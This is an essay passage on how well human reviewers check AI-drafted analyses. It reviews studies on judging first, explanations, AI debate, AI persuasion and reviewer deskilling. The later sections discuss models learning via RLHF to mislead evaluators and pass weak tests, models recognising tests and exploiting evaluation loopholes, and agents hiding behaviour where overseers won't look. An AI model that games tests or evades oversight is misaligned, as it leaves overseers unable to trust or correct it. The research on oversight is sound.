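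A drawback of the test is that on some reports the model would argue for the option it would not have chosen by itself, when the analyst might have had good reasons to agree with its usual choice. Both options have to be defensible, and someone has to decide in advance whether they are. An organisation would presumably want to tell its reviewers that it runs such tests, even if it doesn't tell them when. Knowing this could make them more careful, which would be welcome, but the results would then be a poor guide to how they worked before.

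Even a flip rate of zero wouldn't mean that the analyst reasoned well. She might choose the neighbouring district every time out of habit, regardless of the model's argument or what had happened there. To find out whether she responds to the evidence, the director would have to vary the evidence too, for instance by giving her some cases in which the neighbouring district has opened a new clinic.

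### From a reviewer's habits to one signature

A flip rate, a hit rate and both of Schemmer's ratios are calculated from many decisions, so they describe how a reviewer usually works. But the director may want to know about the report on his desk, for which the analyst saw only one draft.

Her habits do let him estimate the odds that the model's lean decided her choice. Suppose her flip rate is 50 points and she never picks an option just to contradict the model. In half of her judgment calls, she would have followed the model whichever option it favored. In another quarter, she would have made the same choice regardless, and the model happened to favor it. So if she chose the model's comparison group this time, there is a two-in-three chance that she would have chosen the other one had the model argued for it. He still can't tell whether she would have done so in this particular report.

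Even these odds hold only if she treated this report like the others. She may have been more careful because the authority was about to spend a lot of money, or less careful because it was the last working day before Christmas. If the authority has replaced the model since the test, her old hit rate may not apply either, because the new model may make different mistakes.

Time logs are the exception, but only when they show that a check didn't happen. If the log shows that she never opened the hospital records before signing, the director knows she didn't check this report against them, whatever she usually does. But he still has to rely on her average if she had them open for three hours.

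## Which review procedures keep the reviewer's judgment independent?

A director whose reviewers mostly defer to the model can have them judge before they see its answer, give them explanations or questions along with the answer, or withhold the answer altogether. Any of these changes might make reviewers follow the model less. But following it less isn't always better, because a reviewer who ignored the model entirely would lose its good advice along with the bad.

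### Judging before seeing the answer

A judge-first procedure requires the reviewer to record her own judgment before she sees the model's. If our analyst first writes down that the nurse visits cut readmissions by 5%, she doesn't start from the draft's 10%, and the gap between the two figures gives her a reason to look for a mistake. Researchers consider this a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem before they accept an answer.

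*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forms of cognitive forcing. Its 199 online participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

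| On questions where the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right picks on these questions, but people without any AI still did far better. Forcing made no difference over all questions, with people picking the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without. A quarter of the questions came with wrong advice, so these averages imply that people were right on about 67% of the remaining questions with forcing and 72% without. This rough calculation suggests that forcing also kept people from using some good advice. The three forms didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a 30-second wait.

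Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Among those who enjoy hard thinking, forcing cut the share who followed wrong advice from 77% to 57%, but they also trusted and liked the system less. The other participants didn't trust or like it less, but the drop in their rate, from 50% to 37%, wasn't statistically significant.

Experts may respond differently, since they have their own ways of working. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's verdicts with each X-ray, and the other eight saw the verdicts only after recording their own. The researchers scored everyone against the majority view of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists.

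| | AI shown immediately | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| X-rays on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The first two rows cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree. The differences in accuracy are small and, with 19 participants, could be due to chance, but they are in the same direction as in the meal experiment. Judging first made people follow the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. It took no extra time, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray.

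The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with it. At the end they still disagreed with it on 11% of findings. The AI was right on 94% of findings and these radiologists on 90%. Each finding was either present or absent, so one side was right in every disagreement, and these figures imply that the AI was right in roughly two out of three of the remaining ones.

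Judging first therefore kept the radiologists' answers independent of the AI, but it wasted most of the help the AI could have given them. Fogliato and colleagues think people would rather avoid the effort of reopening a finished diagnosis. They suggest studying a version in which radiologists see the AI's verdict at the start but must write down their reasons, or get a second opinion, when they disagree with it on a critical finding. That would make agreeing with the AI the easier option. A director who uses a judge-first procedure could instead ask for a reason whenever the analyst's first figure differs from the model's, whichever figure she ends up using.

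### When the AI breaks down

The most discouraging result for judge-first procedures, in which reviewers form a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, comes from a randomised trial published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI while the researchers lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. In the last block, where the researchers had also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

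An AI with a reliability of 0% is wrong every time, so the physicians could get a case right only by rejecting its answer. They must have done so in at least 58% of the cases. They were not deferring blindly, but only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked.

Neely doesn't explain why the judge-first group did worse, but the physicians' first judgments may have been poor when the cues were mismatched. Judging first protects a reviewer only if her first judgment is good. The meal experiment differed in this respect, because people found the right ingredient about half the time without help, so their own opinion was a much better guide than a wrong suggestion.

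Poor first judgments can't be the whole explanation, because the other group heard the same sounds. Perhaps a physician who had already chosen a wrong answer saw the AI give the same one and took this as confirmation. The judge-first group may also have paid less attention to the AI. The veterinary radiologists often spent little time on the AI's verdicts after recording their own, and a physician who did the same would have been slow to notice that the AI had stopped working. Someone who had to start from the AI's answer had more opportunity to compare it with the sound and become suspicious.

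These explanations are guesses, and the gap may also be due to chance. If the two groups were the same size, each had only 24 physicians, so a few people who struggled in the last block could account for much of the gap. The trial also tested only one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes a planned experiment that will vary both the order and warnings about accuracy over repeated forecasts, but there are no results yet.

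The two experiments also tested different skills. In the meal experiment, people had to recognise wrong suggestions scattered among right ones. The physicians had to recognise that the system itself was bad, which is difficult for anyone who sees only a few cases. Suppose a model's accuracy has dropped from 90% to 60%, and a reviewer thoroughly checks ten of its answers. She still has about a one-in-six chance of finding at least eight of them right, which would give her little reason for alarm.

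An organisation that collects the results of a thousand checks would almost certainly notice such a drop. According to Neely, the trial's researchers therefore recommend that organisations monitor patterns across thousands of decisions. Neely would add seeded errors and a threshold at which the machine must defer to a person. Monitoring gives a reviewer a warning she probably couldn't have worked out for herself, though it doesn't make her more independent.

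### Explanations that are easy to check

Explanations often fail at their purpose, which is to let the reviewer assess the model's reasons as well as its answer. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. An explanation can make a system look competent to someone who hasn't evaluated the reasons given.

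In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how this happens. They asked 200 people to judge, with advice from an AI, whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The researchers had tampered with the AI's input data so that it was right only half the time. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer.

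People who saw these explanations found the AI somewhat more transparent. People who found it more transparent switched more often from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and also from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. The estimated effect was about 0.17 in both cases. For the harmful switches, the researchers split it into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through trust and responsibility

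0.173 = −0.255 + 0.428.

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible for the outcome, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more harmful switches. This indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

These links are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers assigned only the explanations at random. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a survey after the task, so some people may have said they trusted the AI because they had just followed it. The correlation between receiving explanations and making harmful switches was only 0.105, which could easily be chance with 200 people. Matschak and colleagues recommend a judge-first procedure as one safeguard but didn't test it. They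 measured every switch from an initial judgment, and people still abandoned an average of one right answer over the twelve cars.

Explanations seem to work better when they make the answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that such explanations reduce over-reliance. In our analyst's case, the model's explanation for choosing the neighbouring district could be that its patients are similar, which sounds sensible but would take days to verify. If the explanation instead listed the patients the model dropped and linked each one to a hospital record, she would need only a few minutes to see that nearly all of them came from one hospital.

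For the AI reviewer that skipped checks to save time, a full check took 27 minutes and missing a mistake was as bad as losing 600 minutes, so checking was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. If a better explanation cut the check to 9 minutes and the check still caught the mistakes, checking would be worthwhile at any error rate above 1.5%.

An alternative is to show the reviewer how the model has done on similar cases. In a study reported in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026), 272 people received information about an AI's performance in one of five ways. Telling them its overall accuracy didn't improve their decisions, but showing them its record on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. The participants didn't report understanding the system any better.

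An analyst can use a record like this to decide which parts of a draft to check. If the model has mishandled missing discharge dates in 6 of its last 20 reports, she should start there. But the record can also let her decide without looking at the evidence, as could the traffic-light colours that some physicians saw beside ChatGPT's recommendations. To keep such a record, the organisation must also find out which earlier reports were wrong, which it may never do for many kinds of analysis.

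### Questions instead of answers

A model could also ask the reviewer questions and leave the answer to her. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a British government unit, tested this approach with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). One group worked alone, a second could consult a chatbot, and a third had to send at least one message to a chatbot that gave ordinary advice. The fourth had to do the same with a chatbot instructed to withhold answers and encourage reflection, for example by asking what the person was assuming.

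The participants faced problems that usually reveal a bias. In one, they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting, and then a library offered a better room for free. Neither group could get its money back, but people who had paid $300 kept the hotel room more often than people who had paid a $30 deposit. In another, they were taxi drivers who had taken the more reliable of two routes to the airport. Those who heard that their passenger had missed the flight were more likely to choose the less reliable route next time.

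| Size of the bias, in percentage points | No chatbot | Chatbot that advises | Chatbot that asks questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money already spent | 29 | 16 | 24 |
| Bad luck on the better route | 32 | 10 | 25 |

The questions didn't significantly reduce the two biases or anchoring on a random number. The ordinary chatbot reduced all three, probably because people accepted the right answers it gave them. But on a fourth problem, about magazine subscriptions, its muddled advice strengthened the effect of a decoy, an option that exists only to make another look good. When both groups later worked on two new problems without a chatbot, they were no less biased than people who had never had one.

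The questions had their clearest effect on problems with no correct answer. Many people think it acceptable to divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five, but unacceptable to push a man in front of it for the same purpose. The chatbot that asked questions narrowed the gap between these answers by about 14 percentage points. People who treat the two cases differently aren't necessarily confused, since many philosophers do so. But the questions evidently made some participants compare the cases, and an analyst must make similar comparisons when choosing between two defensible methods.

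Among participants who were asked questions, 35% gave up before the end, compared with 6% of those who worked alone. Those who finished typically took almost ten minutes instead of six. BIT warns that the people who left differed from those who stayed, which could have weakened or even reversed some of the results. The trial also didn't test whether questions help people resist a model's wrong advice, because the chatbot that asked them gave no advice.

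"Reflection machines" are meant to keep a reviewer's judgment independent. Jovchevski and colleagues take the idea from Pim Haselager and others, who proposed it for medicine. The machine prompts a doctor to consider why the system might have made its recommendation, whether another diagnosis fits, and what the system may have missed. It might flag an unusual patient or conflicting data.

Someone who has to answer such questions every day may start to type whatever gets them through. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that this could turn reflection into another rubber stamp. They think a good design can counter this with unpredictable follow-up questions that require details of the case. They concede that the method needs some time, which rules it out where people must decide within seconds.

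The machine might also introduce bias. Jovchevski and colleagues consider the risk small because the machine asks questions rather than stating facts, which leaves a person less to defer to. I expect this argument to hold better for errors than for judgment calls.

 A machine that asks about the winter but never about the new clinic has still influenced which objections the analyst considers.

The wording of the sign-off can also encourage reflection, and changing it takes almost no effort. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a later experiment by Skitka's group, who ran the early flight-task study. Participants made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable only for a tracking task. A sign-off could read "I have compared these figures with the hospital records" instead of "I have reviewed this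 report", so that the analyst is accountable for a claim that can turn out to be false and not just for a step in a process.

### Keeping the answer out of sight

In a blind second reading, the reviewer analyses the same evidence as the model by herself and never sees the model's answer. Someone else then compares the two results. The procedures above all eventually show her that answer before she makes her final decision.

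When the analyst and the model make their mistakes independently, their agreement is evidence that an answer is right. If each is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, they will agree on 68% of them, and 94% of the answers they agree on will be right. A third person can examine the 32% on which they disagree.

In the chest X-ray study, few cases were best left to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction, which is a reason to take this option seriously. But an analyst who has picked up the model's biases, as people did in the experiments with the invented disease, would make the same mistakes as the model even without seeing its draft.

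This procedure requires doing the whole analysis twice. An authority that can't do that for every report could do it for one in ten. That would show how often the analyst and the model differ, but it wouldn't keep the analyst's judgment independent on the other nine.

Forensic science uses a less demanding form of separation called sequential unmasking, which the psychologist Itiel Dror has promoted. A fingerprint examiner records what she can see in the print from the crime scene before looking at the suspect's, because the suspect's print might otherwise lead her to find matching details in a smudge. The procedure controls the order in which she receives all the information that could sway her, whereas an ordinary judge-first rule withholds only the final answer.

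The health authority could apply the same principle to a model's draft. The analyst would first see a description of the records and choose a comparison group. She would then see, in order, which patients the model had dropped, its estimate, and its recommendation, and she would write down her view before each step. She would choose the comparison group before knowing the result, so she couldn't favor one that gave a more convenient result. This takes less work than a second analysis, but the authority would need software that releases the draft in stages. An analyst who had already heard the headline figure from a colleague would also gain little from the procedure.

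### Settling judgment calls before the model runs

A reviewer may never notice that an analysis involved a judgment call. One remedy is to make that call before the model starts. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* tested what happens when the instructions leave an AI agent less discretion.

 

In this 2026 paper, agents analysed data on an exposure and a disease, and the task's framing either fitted or went against the model's existing leanings. With neutral instructions, the share of runs in which the GLM-5.2 agent reached a given conclusion differed by 88 percentage points between the two framings. The gap fell to 72 points when the instructions specified the total effect of the exposure as the goal, and to 54 when they also identified which variables recorded what happened after the exposure.

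The last detail matters because adjusting for something the exposure caused can hide part of the exposure's effect. If the nurses persuaded patients to take their medicine, an analysis that adjusted for medicine use would leave out some of the benefit of the visits. An analyst who knows this can specify in advance that she wants the total effect, which leaves fewer choices to the model. The experiment tested an agent, not human reviewers, and a gap of 54 points is still large. But if the analyst makes a choice before the model runs, she at least can't have taken it from the model's draft.

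She can do this only for choices she foresees. For other choices, the farm study's researchers propose that the agent ask for the expert's view first, or present the arguments for every option. The meal, X-ray and heart-sound experiments tested judge-first procedures like the first proposal, but only on questions with a correct answer, so they don't show whether an expert who has stated a preference for one weighting of the farms will keep it. In the farm study itself, participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other, which suggests that stating a view offers limited protection against a one-sided argument.

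Giving reviewers arguments for every option would directly address the one-sidedness. The farm study had no group that heard both sides, so it can't show how far this would lower the 72-point flip rate. A follow-up could give everyone both arguments and use a coin toss to decide which one the agent presents first or recommends. If people's choices still followed the coin toss, balanced arguments wouldn't be enough to keep their judgment independent.

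A related proposal, by Herman Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman, is to build "defeaters" into a system. Jovchevski and colleagues explain that an undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data behind a recommendation, while a rebutting defeater supplies evidence for a different conclusion. If the system recommends one diagnosis, a rebutting defeater might show the laboratory results that fit another. For the nurse-visit report, it might show the estimate from using the same district a year earlier. Too many defeaters would overwhelm the reviewer or lead her to ignore them, so the system should probably show them only for choices that change the conclusion.

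### Fitting the procedure to the task

The right procedure depends mainly on whether the task has a correct answer, and on how much it costs the reviewer to find it.

| Kind of task | Procedure to try first | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer can check the answer quickly, as with a count or a list of dropped patients | Explanations that link to the evidence | She may read the explanation and skip the evidence |
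| She can form a good opinion in reasonable time | Judge first, then give a reason for every answer she keeps or changes | She may cling to her first answer |
| A mistake would be serious and checking is slow | Blind second reading, with a third person for disagreements | Twice the work |
| An expected result could sway her reading of the evidence | Sequential unmasking | Someone has to control what she sees |
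| The evidence can't settle the choice | Choose before the model runs, or see the case for each option | She may not foresee the choice |
| She makes many similar decisions and the model may deteriorate | Monitoring across the organisation | Someone has to establish the correct answers later |

Most reports contain several of these tasks, so one procedure for the whole document will usually suit only part of it. Before the model starts on the nurse-visit study, the analyst and her director could spend an hour writing down which comparison group to use, how to count patients who died, and how large an effect would justify the cost. The model could then link each patient it excluded to the hospital record, so that the analyst could check the exclusions in an afternoon. If the authority were about to spend millions based on the result, it could pay a second analyst to estimate the effect without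 seeing the draft.

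## Can human sign-off check a system more capable than the reviewer?

Most procedures that protect a reviewer's judgment assume that she could have done the analysis herself. Forming her own judgment before seeing the model's answer helps only if that judgment is reasonably reliable, and a blind second reading needs someone who can reach a result independently. Suppose the health authority's next model drops the comparison group and uses a statistical method that nobody on staff can follow, but that usually gives better estimates than the analyst does. She can't redo the work, and if her rough estimate differs from the model's, hers is probably the wrong one.

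The reviewer may still be able to check the result, because some answers are easy to confirm however hard they were to find. If this answer is hard to confirm, she has little to go on except the model's own argument for it.

### Answers that are easy to check

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. He said finding the factors had taken him years of Sundays. Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm the answer in a few minutes, without knowing how he found it or whether he was a good mathematician.

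A machine-checked proof has the same advantage. The model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program verifies that every step follows from earlier ones. The reviewer doesn't have to follow the proof or trust the model, but she does have to read the statement that the model proved, because the program will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. By signing, she can then vouch that this is the theorem people wanted, which she may be able to judge even if she can't understand the proof.

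Few reports can be checked this well. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that evaluating a scientific explanation or a new hypothesis often takes more than checking a final answer. A program could confirm that the model's code for the nurse-visit study calculates what the report describes, but not that the neighbouring district was a fair comparison.

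Even a good check protects only the people who use it. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund lowered it by almost 30.

Partial checks are also risky because a model can learn to pass them. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that would get high ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this made models better at their tasks or only better at winning approval. In one experiment, computer science and engineering students had ten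 minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They usually tried only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests.

After this training, the model's programs were hardly more likely to be correct, but the students accepted wrong ones about 18 percentage points more often. The programs were also harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote despite being partly wrong. In another experiment, evaluators had three minutes to judge answers about a long text, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The model had learned to pick out favourable evidence or make it up.

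These models were small and the evaluators were hurried, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would mislead a careful analyst. But nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The training rewarded any answer the evaluators approved, and some of those answers were wrong. If developers train a model on analysts' approvals, they may teach it which mistakes analysts miss.

### Letting two models argue

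In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a way to help people judge answers they couldn't have found themselves. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The researchers hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose. In the nurse-visit study, one model might defend the neighbouring district as a comparison while the other attacks it. Mentioning the new clinic would help the attacking model win, but it wouldn't help a model defending its own draft.

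Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that judges did better still when the debaters were more persuasive. However, the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see, so the judges lacked information but not necessarily ability. In later experiments without a hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat letting judges answer directly. Our analyst has the hospital records but can't follow the method, so her situation is closer to the later experiments.

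In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments of this kind with 507 human participants. Each question offered one true and one false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and, in a separate condition, argued alone for one of the two statements.

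| What happened | Right beforehand | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One model argued for one statement | 51% | 49% |
| Two models debated | 41% | 58% |
| Two models debated, then judges voted, weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

The setup in the first row is the closest to ordinary sign-off, and the model's argument didn't help people find the truth in it. The model argued for the false statement as often as for the true one, whereas a good model's drafts are usually right. An analyst who believed everything a good model wrote would be right more often than these judges, but only because of the model's accuracy.

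Debate helped, though it left judges wrong in more than four cases out of ten. Only about 90 people seem to have judged a debate alone, based on the percentages, so their final accuracy might have been no better than chance. Voting helped more, but discussion among the judges after a debate made almost no difference. Across the debate and discussion groups, judges who were at least 75% confident after reading the debate were right 74% of the time. An organisation could act on the confident verdicts and send the other cases to someone with more time or knowledge.

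A judge can also favour a side because of how it argues. Liu and colleagues asked 369 people to read an AI debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a human bias, by anchoring readers on an early claim, using fallacies, adding jargon or making the speeches longer. The facts of the story stayed the same. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. Only 30% of participants could tell which side's speeches had been rewritten.

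The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so less carefully chosen rhetoric might have had less effect. Speaking order mattered more. People named the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing him spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. If the director organises a debate about the nurse-visit report, he should at least have some reviewers read the sides in the opposite order.

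Participants who cited physical evidence when they explained their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive. The first group may have been better at the task anyway. Still, asking reviewers to name the evidence that decided the matter takes almost no effort, and makes them less likely to sign off just because one side sounded better.

Debate also has a limit that better presentation won't remove. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared oversight methods in four games. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method worked less well as the system grew stronger. A debate may let our analyst judge a model somewhat more capable than she is, but it gives no assurance about one that is far more capable.

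### Persuasion by a better arguer

AI systems already persuade people more effectively than elite debaters in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Each side discussed British policy with members of the public. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare, but the AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

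The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. When it had to write messages as short and as slowly as a debater's, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under those limits and about 37 without them. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. People's sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was wrong.

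This is a reason to avoid long, thorough drafts when a human has to sign off. Forty pages of figures may persuade the analyst more than four would, even if the extra figures are wrong or irrelevant. The director could limit the model's draft to the few claims its recommendation depends on, each linked to the records. The experiment didn't test reviewers, so a shorter draft may not make them harder to persuade, but they could at least check everything in it.

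One could object that AI persuasion is much weaker outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that it has not shown up in the real world, and the best field experiment so far partly supports him. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot in their ordinary lives. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

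After five weeks, only a third of the covert chatbot's users had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40% of users still never saw a mention. This limited exposure is reassuring about elections, since a chatbot can't make people talk about politics. A reviewer, however, has to read the model's case on the exact question she is deciding.

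An earlier test by Velez and colleagues comes closer to her position. They paid the same pool of participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to be either favourable or balanced about it. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as the eight covert weeks did, and much of the shift remained three weeks later.

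The effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations had mostly faded when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, falling from about 13 points to 2. That wouldn't help an analyst who signs off on Friday, because the model's argument only has to convince her until then.

### Losing the skill to disagree

Reviewing may also make a capable reviewer less capable. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths that could turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out such growths. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI and found that the share in which doctors detected at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before the system's introduction to 22.4% in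 the three months after.

The study didn't randomly assign doctors or patients, and the two groups of patients came from different months. The later patients may have had fewer growths to find. The drop is large enough to worry about, but the study can't show that the AI caused it.

A newer trial found no such drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through more than 5,000 examinations, first without an AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Less experienced doctors found more while using the AI, but showed no lasting gain or loss after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

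This trial is better designed because it followed the same doctors through a planned removal of the AI, but it doesn't settle the matter. The uncertainty range for the experienced doctors still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. In both studies, the doctors also still did most of the work, handling the instrument and looking at the screen. An analyst whose model cleans the data, chooses the method and writes the report gets much less practice, so she may lose more skill.

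In an essay abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), the legal scholar Thomas Smith considers advice that is reliably better than the decision-maker's own judgment. He argues that deferring to such advice is often rational, but that people who defer throughout a career, in institutions that demand reasons only from those who disagree, may lose the abilities on which human control depends. This loss would be hard to prevent. Telling people to be braver won't help, because each of their decisions was sound.

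Studies of individual errors miss the harm Smith describes. If our analyst defers to the model on 200 reports and it is right about all of them, she has made no mistake that anyone could correct. The harm appears only on the 201st, when the model is wrong and she can no longer recognize a bad comparison group. Its seriousness depends on how fast skill decays, which the colonoscopy studies don't settle.

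People who review the work of AI agents can become fatigued as well as out of practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying attention to what they approve. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of these systems wears down the attention and critical thinking that supervision requires. They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat tired approvals as signs of success, training may favour smooth, confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would tire or lull reviewers further. The loop is a hypothesis, but Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that part of it can happen.

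According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Anthropic's data also suggest that experienced users more often let agents proceed without asking for approval, but interrupt them more often too. These users may have learned which actions to check, or they may have stopped checking most actions and now react only to obvious trouble. The frequency of interruptions, like an override rate, can't show which explanation is right.

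### When the analysis is about AI safety

Researchers also use AI agents to help test whether AI systems are safe, so a model's assumptions can shape the tests meant to check models.

Suppose a company asks an agent to test whether a new model deceives its users, and won't release the model if it does so in more than 10% of conversations. The agent writes 200 test conversations and scores them. In 12, the new model states something it has reason to believe is false. In another 30, it says only true things but leaves the user with a false impression. If deception means stating falsehoods, the rate is 6% and the model passes. If it includes misleading omissions, the rate is 21% and the model fails. (These numbers are invented.)

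The agent chose the narrow definition and gave a sensible reason for it. A safety researcher could read all 200 conversations, find every score correct under that definition, and sign off, even if the agent was hiding nothing. In the farm study, an honest agent that argued for one side settled most of the experts' judgment calls. Defining deception is the same kind of judgment call. That study wasn't about safety research, so its flip rate may not apply here. But a researcher who is used to the agent's definitions would have even less reason to notice that this one was a choice.

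Tests have become less trustworthy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If the new model recognises the agent's 200 conversations as a test, even the 21% may be too low, and our safety researcher could check the scoring perfectly without finding this out.

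If a model did have aims of its own, it could do more than pick a definition. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that such a system might use persuasion on its auditors. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict what an overseer won't inspect could confine its problematic behaviour to those areas. Neither paper shows a model doing this to safety researchers. Still, a safety team can't treat a good argument from the system it is examining like one from a disinterested colleague.

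Another model could do the reviewing without getting tired, but presentation affects models too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. They kept the recommendations and evidence the same but varied what they said about how the recommending system had supposedly checked its work, from nothing to a long description with false claims of verification.

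The reviewing models caught more than 99% of the errors regardless of how long the account of checking was, but longer accounts made some of them too suspicious. The worst affected model rejected 58% of the correct recommendations when it saw no account of checking and 96% when it saw the most detailed one. Two frontier models barely changed, so better models may not have this problem. The models could always see a customer review that revealed the error, so these results don't show how well they would catch errors they had to search for.

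Debate doesn't reliably help model reviewers either. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. A safety team that wants a model to review its work would first have to test the model on the kinds of errors the team expects, and someone would have to judge that test too.

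### Supporting the signature

Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to keep human oversight and give people what they need to do it. They would have agents ask for fewer and better-chosen approvals. Reviewers would take breaks, regularly do the underlying work without AI, and be tested with planted errors that show when their attention has slipped. Nobody who benefits from an approval would give it.

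Smith's reason for keeping the signature doesn't depend on catching errors. When an official decides about someone else's life, he argues, that person is entitled to a decision from an office that can answer for it. A judge who uses a machine's analysis must therefore adopt it as their own, not merely sign it. On this view, somebody at the health authority owes reasons to a patient who loses her nurse visits, even if the model is right.

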